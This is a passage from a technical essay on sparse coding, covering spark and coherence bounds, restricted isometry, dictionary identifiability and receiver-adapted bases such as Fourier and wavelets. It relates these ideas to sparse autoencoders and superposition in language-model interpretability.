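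The running example s = (5, 1, 1, 1) has no such tie, although its code 4e1 + 2w1 also has two non-zeros. If another code had two non-zeros, subtracting it from 4e1 + 2w1 would give a combination of at most four atoms that sums to zero. Because the spark is 4, the combination would have to use exactly four atoms, two spikes and two waves, with weights of 4 on e1 and 2 on w1. The two spikes are zero at the other two samples, so the waves would have to cancel each other there, which requires weights of equal size. The spikes would then need weights of that size too. Since 4 and 2 differ, this is impossible, and 4e1 + 2w1 is the unique sparsest code even though the spark theorem doesn't guarantee it.

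Ties between two-atom codes in this dictionary are rare because they require weights of exactly equal size. The theorem has to allow for them because it covers every code with a given number of non-zeros, whatever the weights. Near-ties matter more in practice. The signal (1.1, 1, 0, 0) has the unique sparsest code 1.1e1 + e2, but w1 + w2 comes within 0.1 of the signal. If the recording is accurate only to 0.1, the two codes are tied.

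### Coherence

Finding the spark of a large dictionary means searching through groups of atoms, which is at least as hard as finding the sparsest code. The coherence μ, the largest absolute inner product between two different unit-length atoms, is much easier to compute. The merged dictionary has 28 pairs of atoms to check. Every spike has an inner product of ½ or −½ with every square wave, and all the other pairs are orthogonal, so μ = ½.

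Low coherence forces the spark to be high. Suppose q atoms, with weights c₁, …, c_q, sum to zero, and let c₁ be the largest weight in absolute value. Taking the inner product of the sum with the first atom gives c₁ plus q − 1 other terms, each no larger than μ|c₁|. These terms have to cancel c₁, so (q − 1)μ ≥ 1. Hence the spark is at least 1 + 1/μ, and a code with k non-zeros is the unique sparsest one whenever

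k < ½(1 + 1/μ).

This condition, from Donoho and Elad, also guarantees that basis pursuit finds the sparsest code, because that code is then the only one with the smallest sum of absolute weights. Finding the sparsest code is NP-hard in general, but linear programming finds it whenever a sufficiently sparse code exists. Bruckstein and colleagues prove that orthogonal matching pursuit also succeeds under this condition. Their guarantee doesn't cover the ten-spike signal on which orthogonal matching pursuit fails, because for ten atoms it requires a coherence below 1/19, and the blended atoms in that dictionary overlap one another by more than 1/10.

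For a pair of orthonormal bases, Elad and Bruckstein obtain a better bound from an uncertainty principle. Suppose a signal of length 1 has P non-zero coefficients in one basis and Q in the other. Its energy, 1, can be written as a sum over all pairs of atoms, one from each basis, where each term is the product of the two coefficients and the atoms' inner product. This sum is at most the coherence μ times the sum of the absolute coefficients in the first basis times the same sum in the second. Since the squared coefficients in each basis add up to 1, these two sums are at most √P and √Q. Therefore PQ ≥ 1/μ², so P + Q ≥ 2/μ, and no signal can be very sparse in both bases if their coherence is low. If a combination of atoms from both bases adds up to zero, the part from one basis is the negative of the part from the other, so the two parts represent the same signal up to sign. The combination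 must then use at least 2/μ atoms, which means the spark is at least 2/μ. For the spikes and square waves this bound is 4, which is the exact value of the spark.

The table compares these guarantees for four samples and for 1,024 samples. In the larger case, the spikes and the 1,024 square waves have a coherence of 1/32.

| Guarantee | Condition on k | Largest k, 4 samples | Largest k, 1,024 samples |
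|---|---|---|---|
| Unique, and found by basis pursuit, in any dictionary | k < ½(1 + 1/μ) | 1 | 16 |
| Unique, in a pair of orthonormal bases | k < 1/μ | 1 | 31 |
| Found by basis pursuit, in a pair of orthonormal bases | k < (√2 − ½)/μ | 1 | 29 |

The limit of 31 can't be raised, because some sums of 32 spikes are also sums of 32 square waves. For other dictionaries, the limit derived from coherence can be far too low. The coherence of two orthonormal bases is never below 1/√n, where n is the signal's length, so these guarantees grow only with the square root of n. A random dictionary for signals of 1,024 samples has spark 1,025, which makes every code with up to 512 non-zeros unique. The largest sparse autoencoder dictionary that Bricken's team trained had 131,072 atoms in 512 dimensions. Any dictionary of that size has a coherence of at least 0.044, so the Donoho–Elad condition can't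 guarantee uniqueness for codes with more than 11 non-zeros.

### Restricted isometry and noise

The restricted isometry property looks at groups of atoms instead of pairs. In words, it requires every small group of atoms to behave almost like an orthonormal set, so that a sparse code and the signal it builds have nearly the same energy. Candes, Romberg and Tao (2005), in *Stable Signal Recovery from Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements*, define δₖ as the smallest number for which

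(1 − δₖ)‖α‖² ≤ ‖Φα‖² ≤ (1 + δₖ)‖α‖²

holds for every code α with at most k non-zeros. If δ₂ₖ is below 1, no combination of 2k or fewer atoms sums to zero, so the spark is more than 2k and every code with k non-zeros is unique. A smaller δ₂ₖ also keeps different sparse codes from building nearly the same signal, which is what one needs when the data contain noise.

Suppose we observe y = Φα + z, where the noise z has length at most ε. We then look for the code with the smallest sum of absolute weights among those that rebuild y to within ε. Candes and his colleagues prove that if α has at most k non-zeros and δ₃ₖ + 3δ₄ₖ < 2, the recovered code α̂ satisfies

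‖α̂ − α‖ ≤ Cε,

with C about 8.8 when δ₄ₖ is 1/5. They argue that no method could do fundamentally better, because even someone who knew in advance which atoms to use would make an error of about ε. If α has many small weights besides its k largest, the bound gains a term proportional to the sum of the small weights' absolute values divided by √k.

Later work relaxed the condition. *Sparse Representation of a Polytope and Recovery of Sparse Signals* (Cai and Zhang, 2013) shows that δ₂ₖ < 1/√2, or about 0.707, guarantees exact recovery without noise and stable recovery with noise. Little room for improvement remains, because *New Bounds for Restricted Isometry Constants* (2009) credits Davies and Gribonval with examples in which recovery fails once δ₂ₖ reaches that value.

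In the merged dictionary δ₂ = ½, so one-atom codes qualify, and Cai and Zhang's formula bounds the error at about 11.8ε. Two-atom codes do not, because the four dependent atoms make δ₄ equal to 1. The corresponding coherence theorem for basis pursuit under noise requires k < ¼(1 + 1/μ), which is 0.75 here, so it does not cover even one-atom codes. Restricted isometry has a much larger advantage in high dimensions. For random dictionaries with p atoms, it allows a number of non-zeros proportional to n/log(p/n), compared with roughly √n from coherence. However, no efficient method is known for checking the property in a given dictionary.

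The recovered weights can be close to the true ones even when the wrong atoms have non-zero weights. Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006), in *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise*, remark that scientists habitually fit sparse models to noisy data and "simply assume that terms appearing in such fitted models are dependable features". They find conditions under which every atom in the recovered code also belongs to the original one. For basis pursuit, this usually means deliberately overstating the noise level by a considerable factor, so that the method leaves out doubtful atoms, which may include some true ones.

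### When the dictionary is unknown

So far we have assumed that the engineer knows the atoms. Researchers who study activations have to learn them from the data, which is a harder problem. Some ambiguity is unavoidable because we can list the atoms in another order, or double an atom and halve its weights, without changing any signal. The useful question is whether the data determine the atoms and weights apart from these changes.

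The answer is easy when each signal uses only one atom, because every data point then lies on a line through the origin in the direction of an atom. If the data include a point on each of p different lines, any dictionary of p atoms that represents each point with a single atom must have an atom along each line. Without the limit of p atoms, we could make every data point its own atom, and every code would still have a single non-zero entry.

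When each signal combines two atoms, the data points lie on planes, each spanned by a pair of atoms, and an atom lies where two planes meet. Identifying the atoms therefore requires data with varied supports, the sets of atoms with non-zero weights. If a click and a steady level always occur together and never with anything else, the data determine the plane they span but not their two directions within it. Any other two directions that span the plane would give equally sparse codes.

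Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, prove a theorem that makes this precise. They assume that a dictionary of p atoms with spark greater than 2k generated the data from codes with at most k non-zeros. If the supports are varied enough, with enough data points for each support, any other dictionary of p atoms that represents the data with k-sparse codes is the same up to order and scale. Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries*, had already proved a version of this, but they also assumed that the other dictionary met the spark condition and that its codes were suitably varied. Removing these assumptions matters in practice because a learned dictionary and its codes may not satisfy them.

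The amount of data needed can be enormous. For a given dictionary, k + 1 random points on every possible support are enough with probability 1. Eight random atoms in four dimensions, used two at a time, have 28 supports, so 84 points are enough. With 1,000 atoms used ten at a time, the same rule gives about 3 × 10²⁴ points. Hillar and Sommer mention experiments that succeeded with less data than their theorems require. Stronger assumptions can also reduce the number. *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (2018) describes results for randomly drawn codes and dictionaries that are not overcomplete. With r atoms, roughly r log r samples suffice if the number of non-zeros in each code grows no faster than √r.

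*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) shows that the data need not contain every support. With eight atoms arranged in a circle, the eight neighbouring pairs are enough, because each atom is the only one that its two pairs have in common. The number of data points needed on each support can still be very large. If the noise is small enough, the error in the recovered atoms is at most proportional to it.

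Their theorem even covers some dictionaries with ties. One example has six atoms, the five spikes e1 to e5 and v = e1 + e3 + e5. The signal e1 + e3 equals v − e5, so it has two different two-atom codes. Data built from neighbouring pairs in the circle e1, e2, e3, e4, e5, v still determine all six atoms, so a dictionary can be identified even when some signals have more than one sparsest code.

The guarantee weakens if the learned dictionary is too large. In the circle of eight, the theorem guarantees recovery of seven true atoms when nine are learned, four when twelve are learned, and none when sixteen are learned. Larger dictionaries may still recover more than this, because Garfinkle and Hillar's conditions are sufficient but not known to be necessary. Checking the conditions is also intractable in general. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) describes early applications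 of such results to sparse autoencoders, but the result it cites assumes exact sparsity and zero reconstruction error.

### The assumption of a sparse source

All these results about recovering a source assume that a sparse source exists. Garfinkle and Hillar summarise the earlier noiseless theorems as showing that a solution is unique "when it exists". *BLISS* (2026), which reviews more recent geometric conditions, likewise states the exact problem for data that have a true sparse factorisation. *Dictionary Identification* (2009) calls it unrealistic to assume that every training sample is ideally sparse, and seeks conditions that allow for samples that are not. It still assumes that there is an original dictionary for an algorithm to recover.

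When the dictionary is known, we can search for a sparse code, but most signals have none. The two-atom signals of the merged dictionary fill only 28 planes in a four-dimensional space, so a signal chosen at random will almost certainly need more atoms. Finding an exact code with two non-zeros is therefore informative, but it does not show how the signal arose. Suppose a machine produces a steady level of 5 and then drops by 4 at the last three samples. In the merged dictionary its output is 10w1 − 4e2 − 4e3 − 4e4, which is again (5, 1, 1, 1). The unique sparsest code is still 4e1 + 2w1, a click on top of a level of 1, although the machine produced neither.

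## Can the receiver of a signal favour one basis?

Comparing codes by sparsity takes into account only the signal and the dictionary. How the signal is used next can also be a reason to prefer one representation. Activations go on to further computation, and recorded sounds usually go to a filter, a classifier or a listener. We can call whatever uses a vector next its reader. Engineers often choose a basis to suit the reader, and one can derive the Fourier basis this way.

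### Filters and the Fourier basis

Consider a filter that averages each sample with the one before it:

yₜ = ½(xₜ + xₜ₋₁).

We treat the four samples as a circle, so the last one comes before the first. The filter then turns s = (5, 1, 1, 1) into (3, 3, 1, 1), which softens the click. In the spike basis, the filter's matrix has eight non-zero entries, because each of the four outputs depends on two inputs.

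The filter is time-invariant, which means that delaying the input by one sample delays the output by one sample and changes nothing else. If M is the filter and S is the delay, which turns (x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) into (x₄, x₁, x₂, x₃), then MS = SM. In *Discovering Transforms*, Bamieh (2018) derives the Fourier basis from this property. He recommends starting from the operations that act on signals and deriving the transform from them.

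The first step is to find the signals that a delay only multiplies by a constant, Sv = λv. Four delays bring a signal back to where it started, so λ⁴ = 1, and λ must be 1, −i, −1 or i, where i is the square root of −1. Up to scale, there is one signal for each value:

- f0 = ½(1, 1, 1, 1), with λ = 1
- f1 = ½(1, i, −1, −i), with λ = −i
- f2 = ½(1, −1, 1, −1), with λ = −1
- f3 = ½(1, −i, −1, i), with λ = i

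These are the Fourier atoms in complex form. The constant and the alternation are the same as before, while f1 and f3 each combine the cosine and the sine.

If v is one of these atoms, then S(Mv) = M(Sv) = λMv, because the filter M and the delay S can be applied in either order. The delay therefore multiplies Mv by λ, just as it does v. The four values of λ are all different, so only multiples of v have this property, and Mv must be one of them. This argument assumes only that M is time-invariant, so every time-invariant filter is diagonal in the Fourier basis. It multiplies each coefficient by its own number, called the gain, and never mixes two coefficients.

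The averaging filter is M = ½(I + S), where I leaves the signal unchanged, so its gains are ½(1 + λ):

| Atom | Gain | Coefficient of s | Coefficient after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| f0 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| f1 | (1 − i)/2 | 2 | 1 − i |
| f2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| f3 | (1 + i)/2 | 2 | 1 + i |

Adding up the atoms, weighted by the new coefficients, gives (3, 3, 1, 1) again. The complex gains describe a loss of about 30% in strength and a delay of half a sample. With the real cosine and sine, the matrix would be slightly more complicated, because a delay turns part of one into the other.

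The Fourier basis also saves computation on long signals. Directly applying a filter that combines all n samples takes about n² multiplications, while using the fast Fourier transform takes on the order of n log n. The averaging filter, however, only adds neighbouring samples and halves the result, without computing any Fourier coefficients. The Fourier basis gives the simplest description of the filter's effect, but that description need not match the steps the filter carries out.

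### Operations on single samples

The spike basis is better for operations that treat each sample separately. A mask that keeps the first sample and sets the other three to zero is diagonal in the spike basis, with gains 1, 0, 0 and 0. In the Fourier basis, all 16 entries of its matrix are ¼, so a constant input produces output at every frequency. Clipping also treats each sample separately, although it is not linear and so has no matrix. Replacing the negative samples of the pure cosine (1, 0, −1, 0) with zero, as ReLU does to negative values in a network layer, gives (1, 0, 0, 0), which contains all the frequencies equally.

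No single basis makes both the mask and the averaging filter diagonal, because diagonal matrices give the same result in either order and these two do not. Masking s and then filtering it gives (2.5, 2.5, 0, 0), while filtering first gives (3, 0, 0, 0). More generally, Bamieh explains that diagonalisable matrices share a diagonalising basis exactly when every pair of them commutes, meaning that the pair has the same product in either order.

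Operations that don't commute may still share a coarser split into subspaces that each operation maps into itself. Bamieh's example is the set of six ways to reorder three samples. All six leave (1, 1, 1) unchanged and map the plane perpendicular to it into itself, but no line in that plane stays in place under all six. If a reader applies these operations, we have a reason to separate the average from the rest, but no reason to prefer particular axes for the rest. The filter and the mask don't share even a coarser split. Any subspace that the filter maps into itself is spanned by Fourier atoms, but the mask turns each atom into a multiple of e1, and writing e1 requires all four atoms.

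### Equal gains and zero gains

Even a single receiver may not determine a basis. The averaging filter does, up to scale, because its four gains are all different. But suppose the filter averages each sample with the one two places earlier, yₜ = ½(xₜ + xₜ₋₂). The gains are then 1, 0, 1 and 0. A mixture of two atoms with the same gain is multiplied by that gain, so the filter is diagonal whichever basis we choose for the plane of f0 and f2, and whichever we choose for the plane of f1 and f3. The square waves also make it diagonal. The filter therefore separates the two planes but gives no reason to choose between the Fourier basis and the square waves.

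A volume control is the extreme case. It multiplies everything by the same number, so it is diagonal in every basis. When gains are nearly equal, a small error in measuring the filter can rotate the recovered atoms by a large angle.

If a reader has zero gain for part of a signal, that part does not affect its output. The averaging filter gives (3, 3, 1, 1) for both s and (6, 0, 2, 0), because these inputs differ only by 2f2, which the filter removes. Anything that receives only the filter's output therefore cannot distinguish them. If a hundred dimensions of a signal have no effect on a reader's output, the reader gives us no reason to prefer one basis for describing those dimensions.

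Diagonalising a filter also can't produce an overcomplete dictionary, because it gives a basis, and a basis for signals of n numbers has exactly n atoms. The merged dictionary of spikes and square waves has more than n atoms, so diagonalisation can't select it, even if the filter's gains are all distinct.

### Wavelets for integral operators

The Fourier shortcut depends on exact time-invariance. In *Fast Wavelet Transforms and Numerical Algorithms I*, Beylkin, Coifman and Rokhlin (1991) looked for a basis suited to a wider class of receivers, namely certain integral operators used to solve the equations of physics. Each output of such an operator is a weighted sum of all the inputs, and the weights vary smoothly except where the input and output positions are close together. A simple example is the set of weights 1/(i − j), for output i and input j with i ≠ j. None of these weights is zero,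 so applying the operator directly to N samples takes about N² multiplications.

Wavelets make most of this matrix negligible because they measure differences. At distances of 100 and 101 the weights are 0.01 and about 0.0099. A Haar wavelet covering these two inputs divides their difference by √2, leaving about 0.00007. Smoother wavelets also cancel straight lines and higher-degree curves, so the entries shrink even faster with distance. The large entries then lie in narrow bands, and one can discard the rest with as small an error as desired. The wavelet basis makes a whole class of operators nearly diagonal, whereas the Fourier basis makes a narrower class exactly diagonal. Beylkin (1993), in *Wavelets and Fast Numerical Algorithms*, describes the general aim of transform methods as moving both the vectors and the operators into coordinates where the computation is faster.

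One of the 1991 tests used weights that depended on position as well as distance, so the Fourier shortcut did not apply. With 1,024 samples, applying the operator took 30.72 seconds directly and 3.30 seconds with wavelets. With 64 samples, the wavelet method was slightly slower, taking 0.16 seconds instead of 0.12. Preparing the compressed matrix for 1,024 samples took another 2,299 seconds, so the method saves time overall only if one applies the same operator at least 84 times.

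These times come from a version of the method that does not use a basis. At each scale it keeps local averages as well as differences, which makes 2N − 2 numbers for N samples. Beylkin and colleagues also describe a version that uses an ordinary wavelet basis, but it can take on the order of N log N steps even to multiply each sample by its own factor, which takes only N steps in the spike basis. So the most convenient representation for a reader can be overcomplete, although diagonalisation alone would never produce one.

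### Bases that separate classes

Saito and Coifman (1995), in *Local Discriminant Bases and Their Applications*, chose a basis for a classifier. They kept the tree of orthonormal bases and the bottom-up search that Coifman and Wickerhauser had used for compression, but replaced entropy with a measure of how differently the classes use the atoms. For each class, they summed the squared coefficients on each atom over the class's training signals, then divided by the class's total energy to get the share on each atom. They then searched for the basis in which these shares differ most between classes. If p and q are the shares of two classes on one atom, the difference can be measured by summing p log(p/q) over the atoms, which is the relative entropy, or more simply by summing (p − q)².

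The new rule can reverse the old ranking. Suppose one class contains only s = (5, 1, 1, 1) and the other contains only (5, −1, 1, −1). Both signals have energy 28 and contain the same click, added to a steady level in the first and to a fast alternation in the second.

| Basis | Energies, first signal | Energies, second signal | Sum of (p − q)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes | 25, 1, 1, 1 | 25, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
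| Pair sums and differences | 18, 2, 8, 0 | 8, 0, 18, 2 | 0.27 |
| Haar | 16, 4, 8, 0 | 4, 4, 18, 2 | 0.32 |
| Pair sums, w3 and w4 | 18, 2, 4, 4 | 8, 0, 16, 4 | 0.32 |
| Square waves | 16, 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 16, 4 | 0.37 |

Entropy ranks the spikes first for s and the square waves last. But the square waves are best for telling these two signals apart and the spikes are worst, because the click, which holds most of the energy, is the same in both.

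The zero for the spikes is too low, though, because the second sample is 1 in one signal and −1 in the other. Its sign alone would distinguish the signals, but squaring discards the sign. *Alternative Local Discriminant Bases Using Empirical Expectation and Variance Estimation* identifies this weakness of the method and describes a later version in which Saito and Coifman compare the full distributions of the coefficients.

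Saito and Coifman tested the original method on two sets of artificial signals, each with three classes. The first set had 32-sample signals made of noisy mixtures of triangular pulses. The second had 128-sample signals containing noisy shapes called cylinders, bells and funnels, which varied in position and length. They trained two classifiers, linear discriminant analysis (LDA) and a classification tree, on 100 signals per class, tested them on 1,000 more per class, and averaged the error rates over ten runs. LDA separates the classes using weighted sums of the coordinates, while a classification tree splits the signals on one coordinate at a time.

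| Signals | Classifier | Error, raw samples | Error, whole new basis | Error, top coordinates only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangles | LDA | 22.65% | 22.65% | 16.16% (top 5) |
| Triangles | Tree | 29.31% | 23.78% | 21.86% (top 5) |
| Shapes | LDA | 12.31% | 12.31% | 8.37% (top 10) |
| Shapes | Tree | 11.28% | 7.60% | 5.54% (top 10) |

For the triangles, even an ideal classifier would make errors about 14% of the time, so 16.16% is close to the limit.

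The change of basis affects the two classifiers differently. LDA can already form any weighted sum of the samples, so it improves only when some coordinates are dropped, which leaves fewer in which to fit noise. The tree improves even with all the coordinates, because each split tests a single coordinate and the basis determines which splits are possible. In the best tree for the shapes, the first split tests the coordinate of an atom near sample 30, where cylinders and funnels jump and bells only begin to rise.

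In a third experiment, Saito and Coifman classified patches of photographs of grass, sand and plastic bubbles. LDA misclassified 5% of the test patches with the top 100 coordinates and 34.67% with the top ten. This result is harder to interpret because some patches overlapped others from the same photograph and there was no baseline on raw pixels, which they considered unworkable with 16,384 pixels per patch. Saito and Coifman report no error rates for the basis that entropy would have chosen. Their results show that a basis fitted to the classes can beat raw samples, but not how much of the gain comes from replacing entropy.

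The method can also separate a signal from its background. Saito and Coifman hid spikes of height 0.01 in sine waves of height 1, and gave the algorithm examples with and without the spikes. Eight of the top 20 atoms lay at low frequencies, and removing them made the spikes visible. The experimenters had to know that the low frequencies were the background, since someone tuning an instrument would want to keep the sine wave and remove the spikes.

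### The listener's ear

In music compression, the receiver is the human ear. Painter and Spanias (2000), in *Perceptual Coding of Digital Audio*, explain that engineers rely on "generalized receiver models" because they lack precise models of high-fidelity audio. Different places along a membrane in the inner ear respond most strongly to different frequencies, so the ear resembles a bank of overlapping filters. The widths of these filters, called critical bands, are about 100 Hz for frequencies up to 500 Hz and about 20% of the centre frequency above that.

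A loud sound can mask a quieter one in the same or a nearby frequency band. In one experiment, a narrow band of noise at 80 decibels was just loud enough to hide a tone at 76 decibels. In another, a tone at 80 decibels could hide noise only up to 56 decibels. An audio coder can leave out whatever is masked, just as one can leave out a part of the signal that a filter multiplies by zero. The part a filter removes is always the same, but what is masked depends on what else is playing. By one estimate that takes masking into account, about 2.1 bits per sample are enough for a copy that listeners can't tell from the original, compared with the 16 bits used on a compact disc.

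The best basis for compressing a sound depends on the sound as well as on the ear. Filter banks that imitate the ear's critical bands work very well for castanets, but less well for a harpsichord, whose many steady harmonics are easier to compress with a larger number of narrow bands. MP3 encoding first divides the spectrum into 32 bands of equal width, unlike those of the ear, and uses a model of hearing to decide how much error to allow in each part of the spectrum.

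The ear more directly influences how long the atoms should be. Rounding a coefficient causes an error that lasts as long as its atom. If a castanet strikes near the end of a block of 2,048 samples, or about 46 milliseconds, the error spreads back into the silence before the strike. A sound can mask what follows it for 50 to 300 milliseconds, but it significantly masks what came before it for only one or two milliseconds, so the listener hears the error as a pre-echo. Many coders therefore switch to shorter atoms around sudden sounds.

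When engineers choose a basis by purpose, they are often choosing it for a particular receiver, and one recording can have several receivers. An equaliser is easiest to describe in the Fourier basis, and a clipping circuit in the sample basis. A classifier may do best with atoms that differ between its classes, and a listener may need short atoms around each castanet strike. Squared error, like a volume control, treats every direction equally, so if compression is judged by squared error, any preference among orthonormal bases must come from the signals themselves.

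## What do sparse autoencoders take from signal processing?

Sparse autoencoders descend from a branch of signal processing in which an algorithm learns the atoms from examples, whereas people designed the spikes, square waves, cosines and wavelets of the earlier sections. The branch's best-known result dates from 1996, when Bruno Olshausen and David Field learned a sparse code for photographs of natural scenes.

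### Dictionaries learned from images

Olshausen and Field treated each small patch of a photograph as a list x of pixel values. They looked for atoms φᵢ and coefficients aᵢ that minimise

‖x − (a₁φ₁ + a₂φ₂ + …)‖²/(2σ²) + λ(|a₁| + |a₂| + …),

averaged over many patches, where σ is the assumed noise level. If the atoms were known, this would be basis pursuit for noisy signals. Since they are not, learning alternates between two steps:

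1. Hold the atoms still and find the best coefficients for each patch with an iterative optimiser.
2. Hold the coefficients still and adjust the atoms slightly to reduce the average error.

The atoms have to keep a fixed length, because doubling an atom and halving its coefficient would otherwise lower the penalty for nothing.

The learned atoms look like small striped patches, each with its own position, orientation and scale, even though the objective has no term for edges or orientations. They resemble both Gabor wavelets (waves that fade out smoothly on all sides) and the patterns that excite simple cells in the visual cortex.

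The early dictionaries had at most about twice as many atoms as dimensions. *Learning real and complex overcomplete representations from the statistics of natural images* (Olshausen, Cadieu and Warland, 2009) describes one with about ten times as many. The training data were about a million patches from 50 photographs, with roughly 100 independent dimensions per patch after preprocessing. A dictionary of 100 atoms again gave striped patches. With 1,024 atoms and only 1% of the coefficients active, the atoms fell into three families: long ridges, round blobs of several sizes, and gratings. The kinds of atoms learned from the same photographs thus depended on the experimenters' choice of dictionary size and sparsity.

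In these codes, a blob-shaped atom can have a large inner product with an edge in the image and still get a coefficient of zero, because a ridge-shaped atom fits the edge better. The optimiser computes the coefficients of overlapping atoms jointly.

### What changed in a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder keeps the linear synthesis and the two-part loss, but replaces the optimiser in step 1 with an encoder that computes the code in one pass. Bricken and colleagues tried several classic dictionary-learning methods before choosing this simpler one, which they call weak. They wanted a method that would scale to billions of activation vectors, and they worried that iterative methods might be "too strong" and recover features that the network itself cannot read. They expected an SAE encoder to have similar powers to a layer of the network because it has much the same form.

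Ordinary SAEs also restrict their latents to zero or positive values. In an image code, one atom can represent an edge that is brighter on the left or on the right, depending on the sign of its coefficient. An ordinary SAE needs separate atoms for opposite directions. This restriction suits a concept like "this text is in French", which has no obvious negative amount. It suits pairs of opposites less well, and *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proposes a different activation function for anticorrelated features.

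People also interpret the atoms differently. An atom learned from photographs is a small picture, but one learned from activations is a list of numbers with no visible meaning, so researchers interpret it by looking at the inputs that activate its latent. They have found latents for the Golden Gate Bridge, sycophantic phrases and Hebrew script. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) points out that this practice assumes a concept is a direction, whereas other kinds of dictionary treat concepts as points.

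### The cost of encoding in one pass

Amortised inference means fitting one function in advance instead of solving a new problem for every input. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes the trade-off as speed in exchange for a restricted set of possible codes. In the running example, the encoder vector (1, −1, 0, 0) correctly extracts the click of 4 from s = (5, 1, 1, 1). If a second click of 3 is added at the second sample, the signal becomes (5, 4, 1, 1), and the same encoder vector wrongly gives 1 instead of 4.

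A better encoder vector does not always exist. Take the three colours from the first section, with red at (1, 0), green at (−½, √3/2) and blue at (−½, −√3/2), and allow at most two colours at a time. Three of the possible inputs are:

- red alone, at (1, 0)
- red and green, at (½, √3/2)
- red and blue, at (½, −√3/2)

The red latent should be 1 for all three points. A ReLU gives equal positive outputs only for equal inner products, and the only vector with the same inner product with all three points is zero, which gives the same output for every input. The right read direction for one colour depends on which others are present, and an iterative method can adjust for this. If it finds that blue is absent, it can read off red with (1, 1/√3), and if green is absent, with (1, −1/√3).

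The amortisation gap is the difference between the best code an SAE encoder can produce and the best sparse code. In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill and Klindt (2024) proved that this gap cannot be zero when features outnumber dimensions and two or more can be active, even if compressed sensing guarantees that the right code is recoverable. Their argument begins with rank. Before the nonlinearity, the encoder's outputs are linear functions of an n-dimensional vector, so they span at most n dimensions, while the codes span as many dimensions as there are features.

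*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to noisy data with features that are either on or off. If an atom is neither orthogonal nor parallel to some other atom, no function of a single inner product gives the exact probability that its feature is on. This covers most SAE designs in use, but not TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest latents and so make each latent compete with all the others. The covered designs lack what Vafaii and colleagues call explaining away. For example, wet grass suggests rain or a sprinkler. A wet roof then makes the sprinkler less likely because it suggests rain, although it is no direct evidence about the sprinkler.

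It is less clear how much the gap matters in practice. In O'Neill and Klindt's synthetic tests, with 16 features in 8 dimensions and three active at a time, the codes from iterative sparse coding had a correlation with the true codes more than 10% higher than an SAE's. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the encoder or the dictionary causes SAEs to fail, testing on combinations of features withheld from training. With the true dictionary, an iterative method called FISTA was about 97% accurate at predicting a label that depended on one feature, for up to 10,000 features. With a dictionary learned by an SAE, it recovered the features hardly better than the SAE's own encoder, because the atoms pointed in the wrong directions, which no encoder can correct. Classical dictionary learning did better with up to a few hundred features, but it also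 failed with thousands.

*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) seems to contradict this. It studies dictionaries with few learned values, which performed worse than ordinary ones on the language models Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-1B. Replacing the encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit, while keeping the same dictionary, recovered most of the difference. This was slower, processing 13,000 tokens (words or word fragments) per second against the encoder's 1.8 million. However, the paper measured how well the language model predicts text when reconstructions replace its activations, whereas Barin-Pacela's team measured agreement with features they had planted. If the dictionary is wrong, a better code can reconstruct activations more accurately without helping to identify the true atoms.

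Vafaii's team developed BeFOND, a method that has no encoder and updates atoms with a rule that compensates for rarely active features. They compared it with standard SAEs on the language model Gemma-2-2B, using 524,288 latents. They measured how well a single latent detects a concept and how well an edit changes one attribute without disturbing others.

| Method | Training tokens | Detection accuracy | Clean edits |
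|---|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | 50 million | 0.789 | 0.827 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 50 million | not stated here | 0.748 |
| Gemma Scope SAE | 8 billion | 0.774 | 0.756 |
| Another iterative method | 50 million | 0.751 | 0.685 |

The method in the last row also refines its code for each input but still does worse than the SAEs, so iteration alone does not guarantee better results.

A strong encoder may still find features that the network cannot read. O'Neill and Klindt consider this concern overly conservative, because a transformer's activations already result from many rounds of computation. They trained an ordinary SAE and one with a more powerful encoder on GPT-2, and found the latents about equally easy to explain, though a latent can be easy to explain without being useful to the network.

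### Frames as a hypothesis about storage

In signal processing, an engineer chooses a frame to represent a signal. Under the superposition hypothesis, the network already has a frame, which is the set of directions along which it stores its features. The mathematics is the same, but proposing a frame now means making a factual claim about the network, which can be false.

Frame theory limits how well such storage can work. Suppose a network stores p features along unit vectors d₁, …, d_p in n dimensions, with p > n. The interference between two features is the inner product of their directions. The squares of these inner products, over all ordered pairs of different features, add up to at least

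p(p − n)/n.

To see why, put all the inner products in a p × p matrix. Its diagonal entries are 1, so its eigenvalues sum to p, and at most n of them are non-zero. The sum of their squares is smallest when they are equal, which gives p²/n. That is also the sum of the squared entries, and removing the p ones on the diagonal leaves the bound. Only tight frames attain it. Dividing by the number of pairs and taking the square root gives the Welch bound on coherence:

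μ ≥ √((p − n)/(n(p − 1))).

The four spikes and four square waves form a tight frame, and their squared overlaps add up to 8, the minimum for eight vectors in four dimensions. Their coherence of 0.5 is above the Welch bound of 0.38 because only 16 of the 28 pairs overlap, those made of a spike and a wave. A set that reaches the Welch bound is called an equiangular tight frame, and every pair in it must overlap equally, as the three colours do.

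When Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks to represent five features in two dimensions, some of the networks arranged the features as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions have an inner product of 0.31 and the others −0.81. The squares add up to 7.5, which is again the minimum. Shi and colleagues describe a measure of how much of a dimension each feature gets, which is one divided by the sum of the feature's squared inner products with all the features, including itself. In the pentagon this is 1/(1 + 1.5) = 2/5, so the five shares add up to two, the number of dimensions.

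When only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, the activation's inner products with the five directions are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Subtracting 0.31 from each and applying a ReLU leaves only feature 1, at 0.69. When features 1 and 3 are both active with strength 1, their sum points exactly along feature 2, with length 0.62. The same procedure then detects only feature 2, as would any method that looks for the sparsest code.

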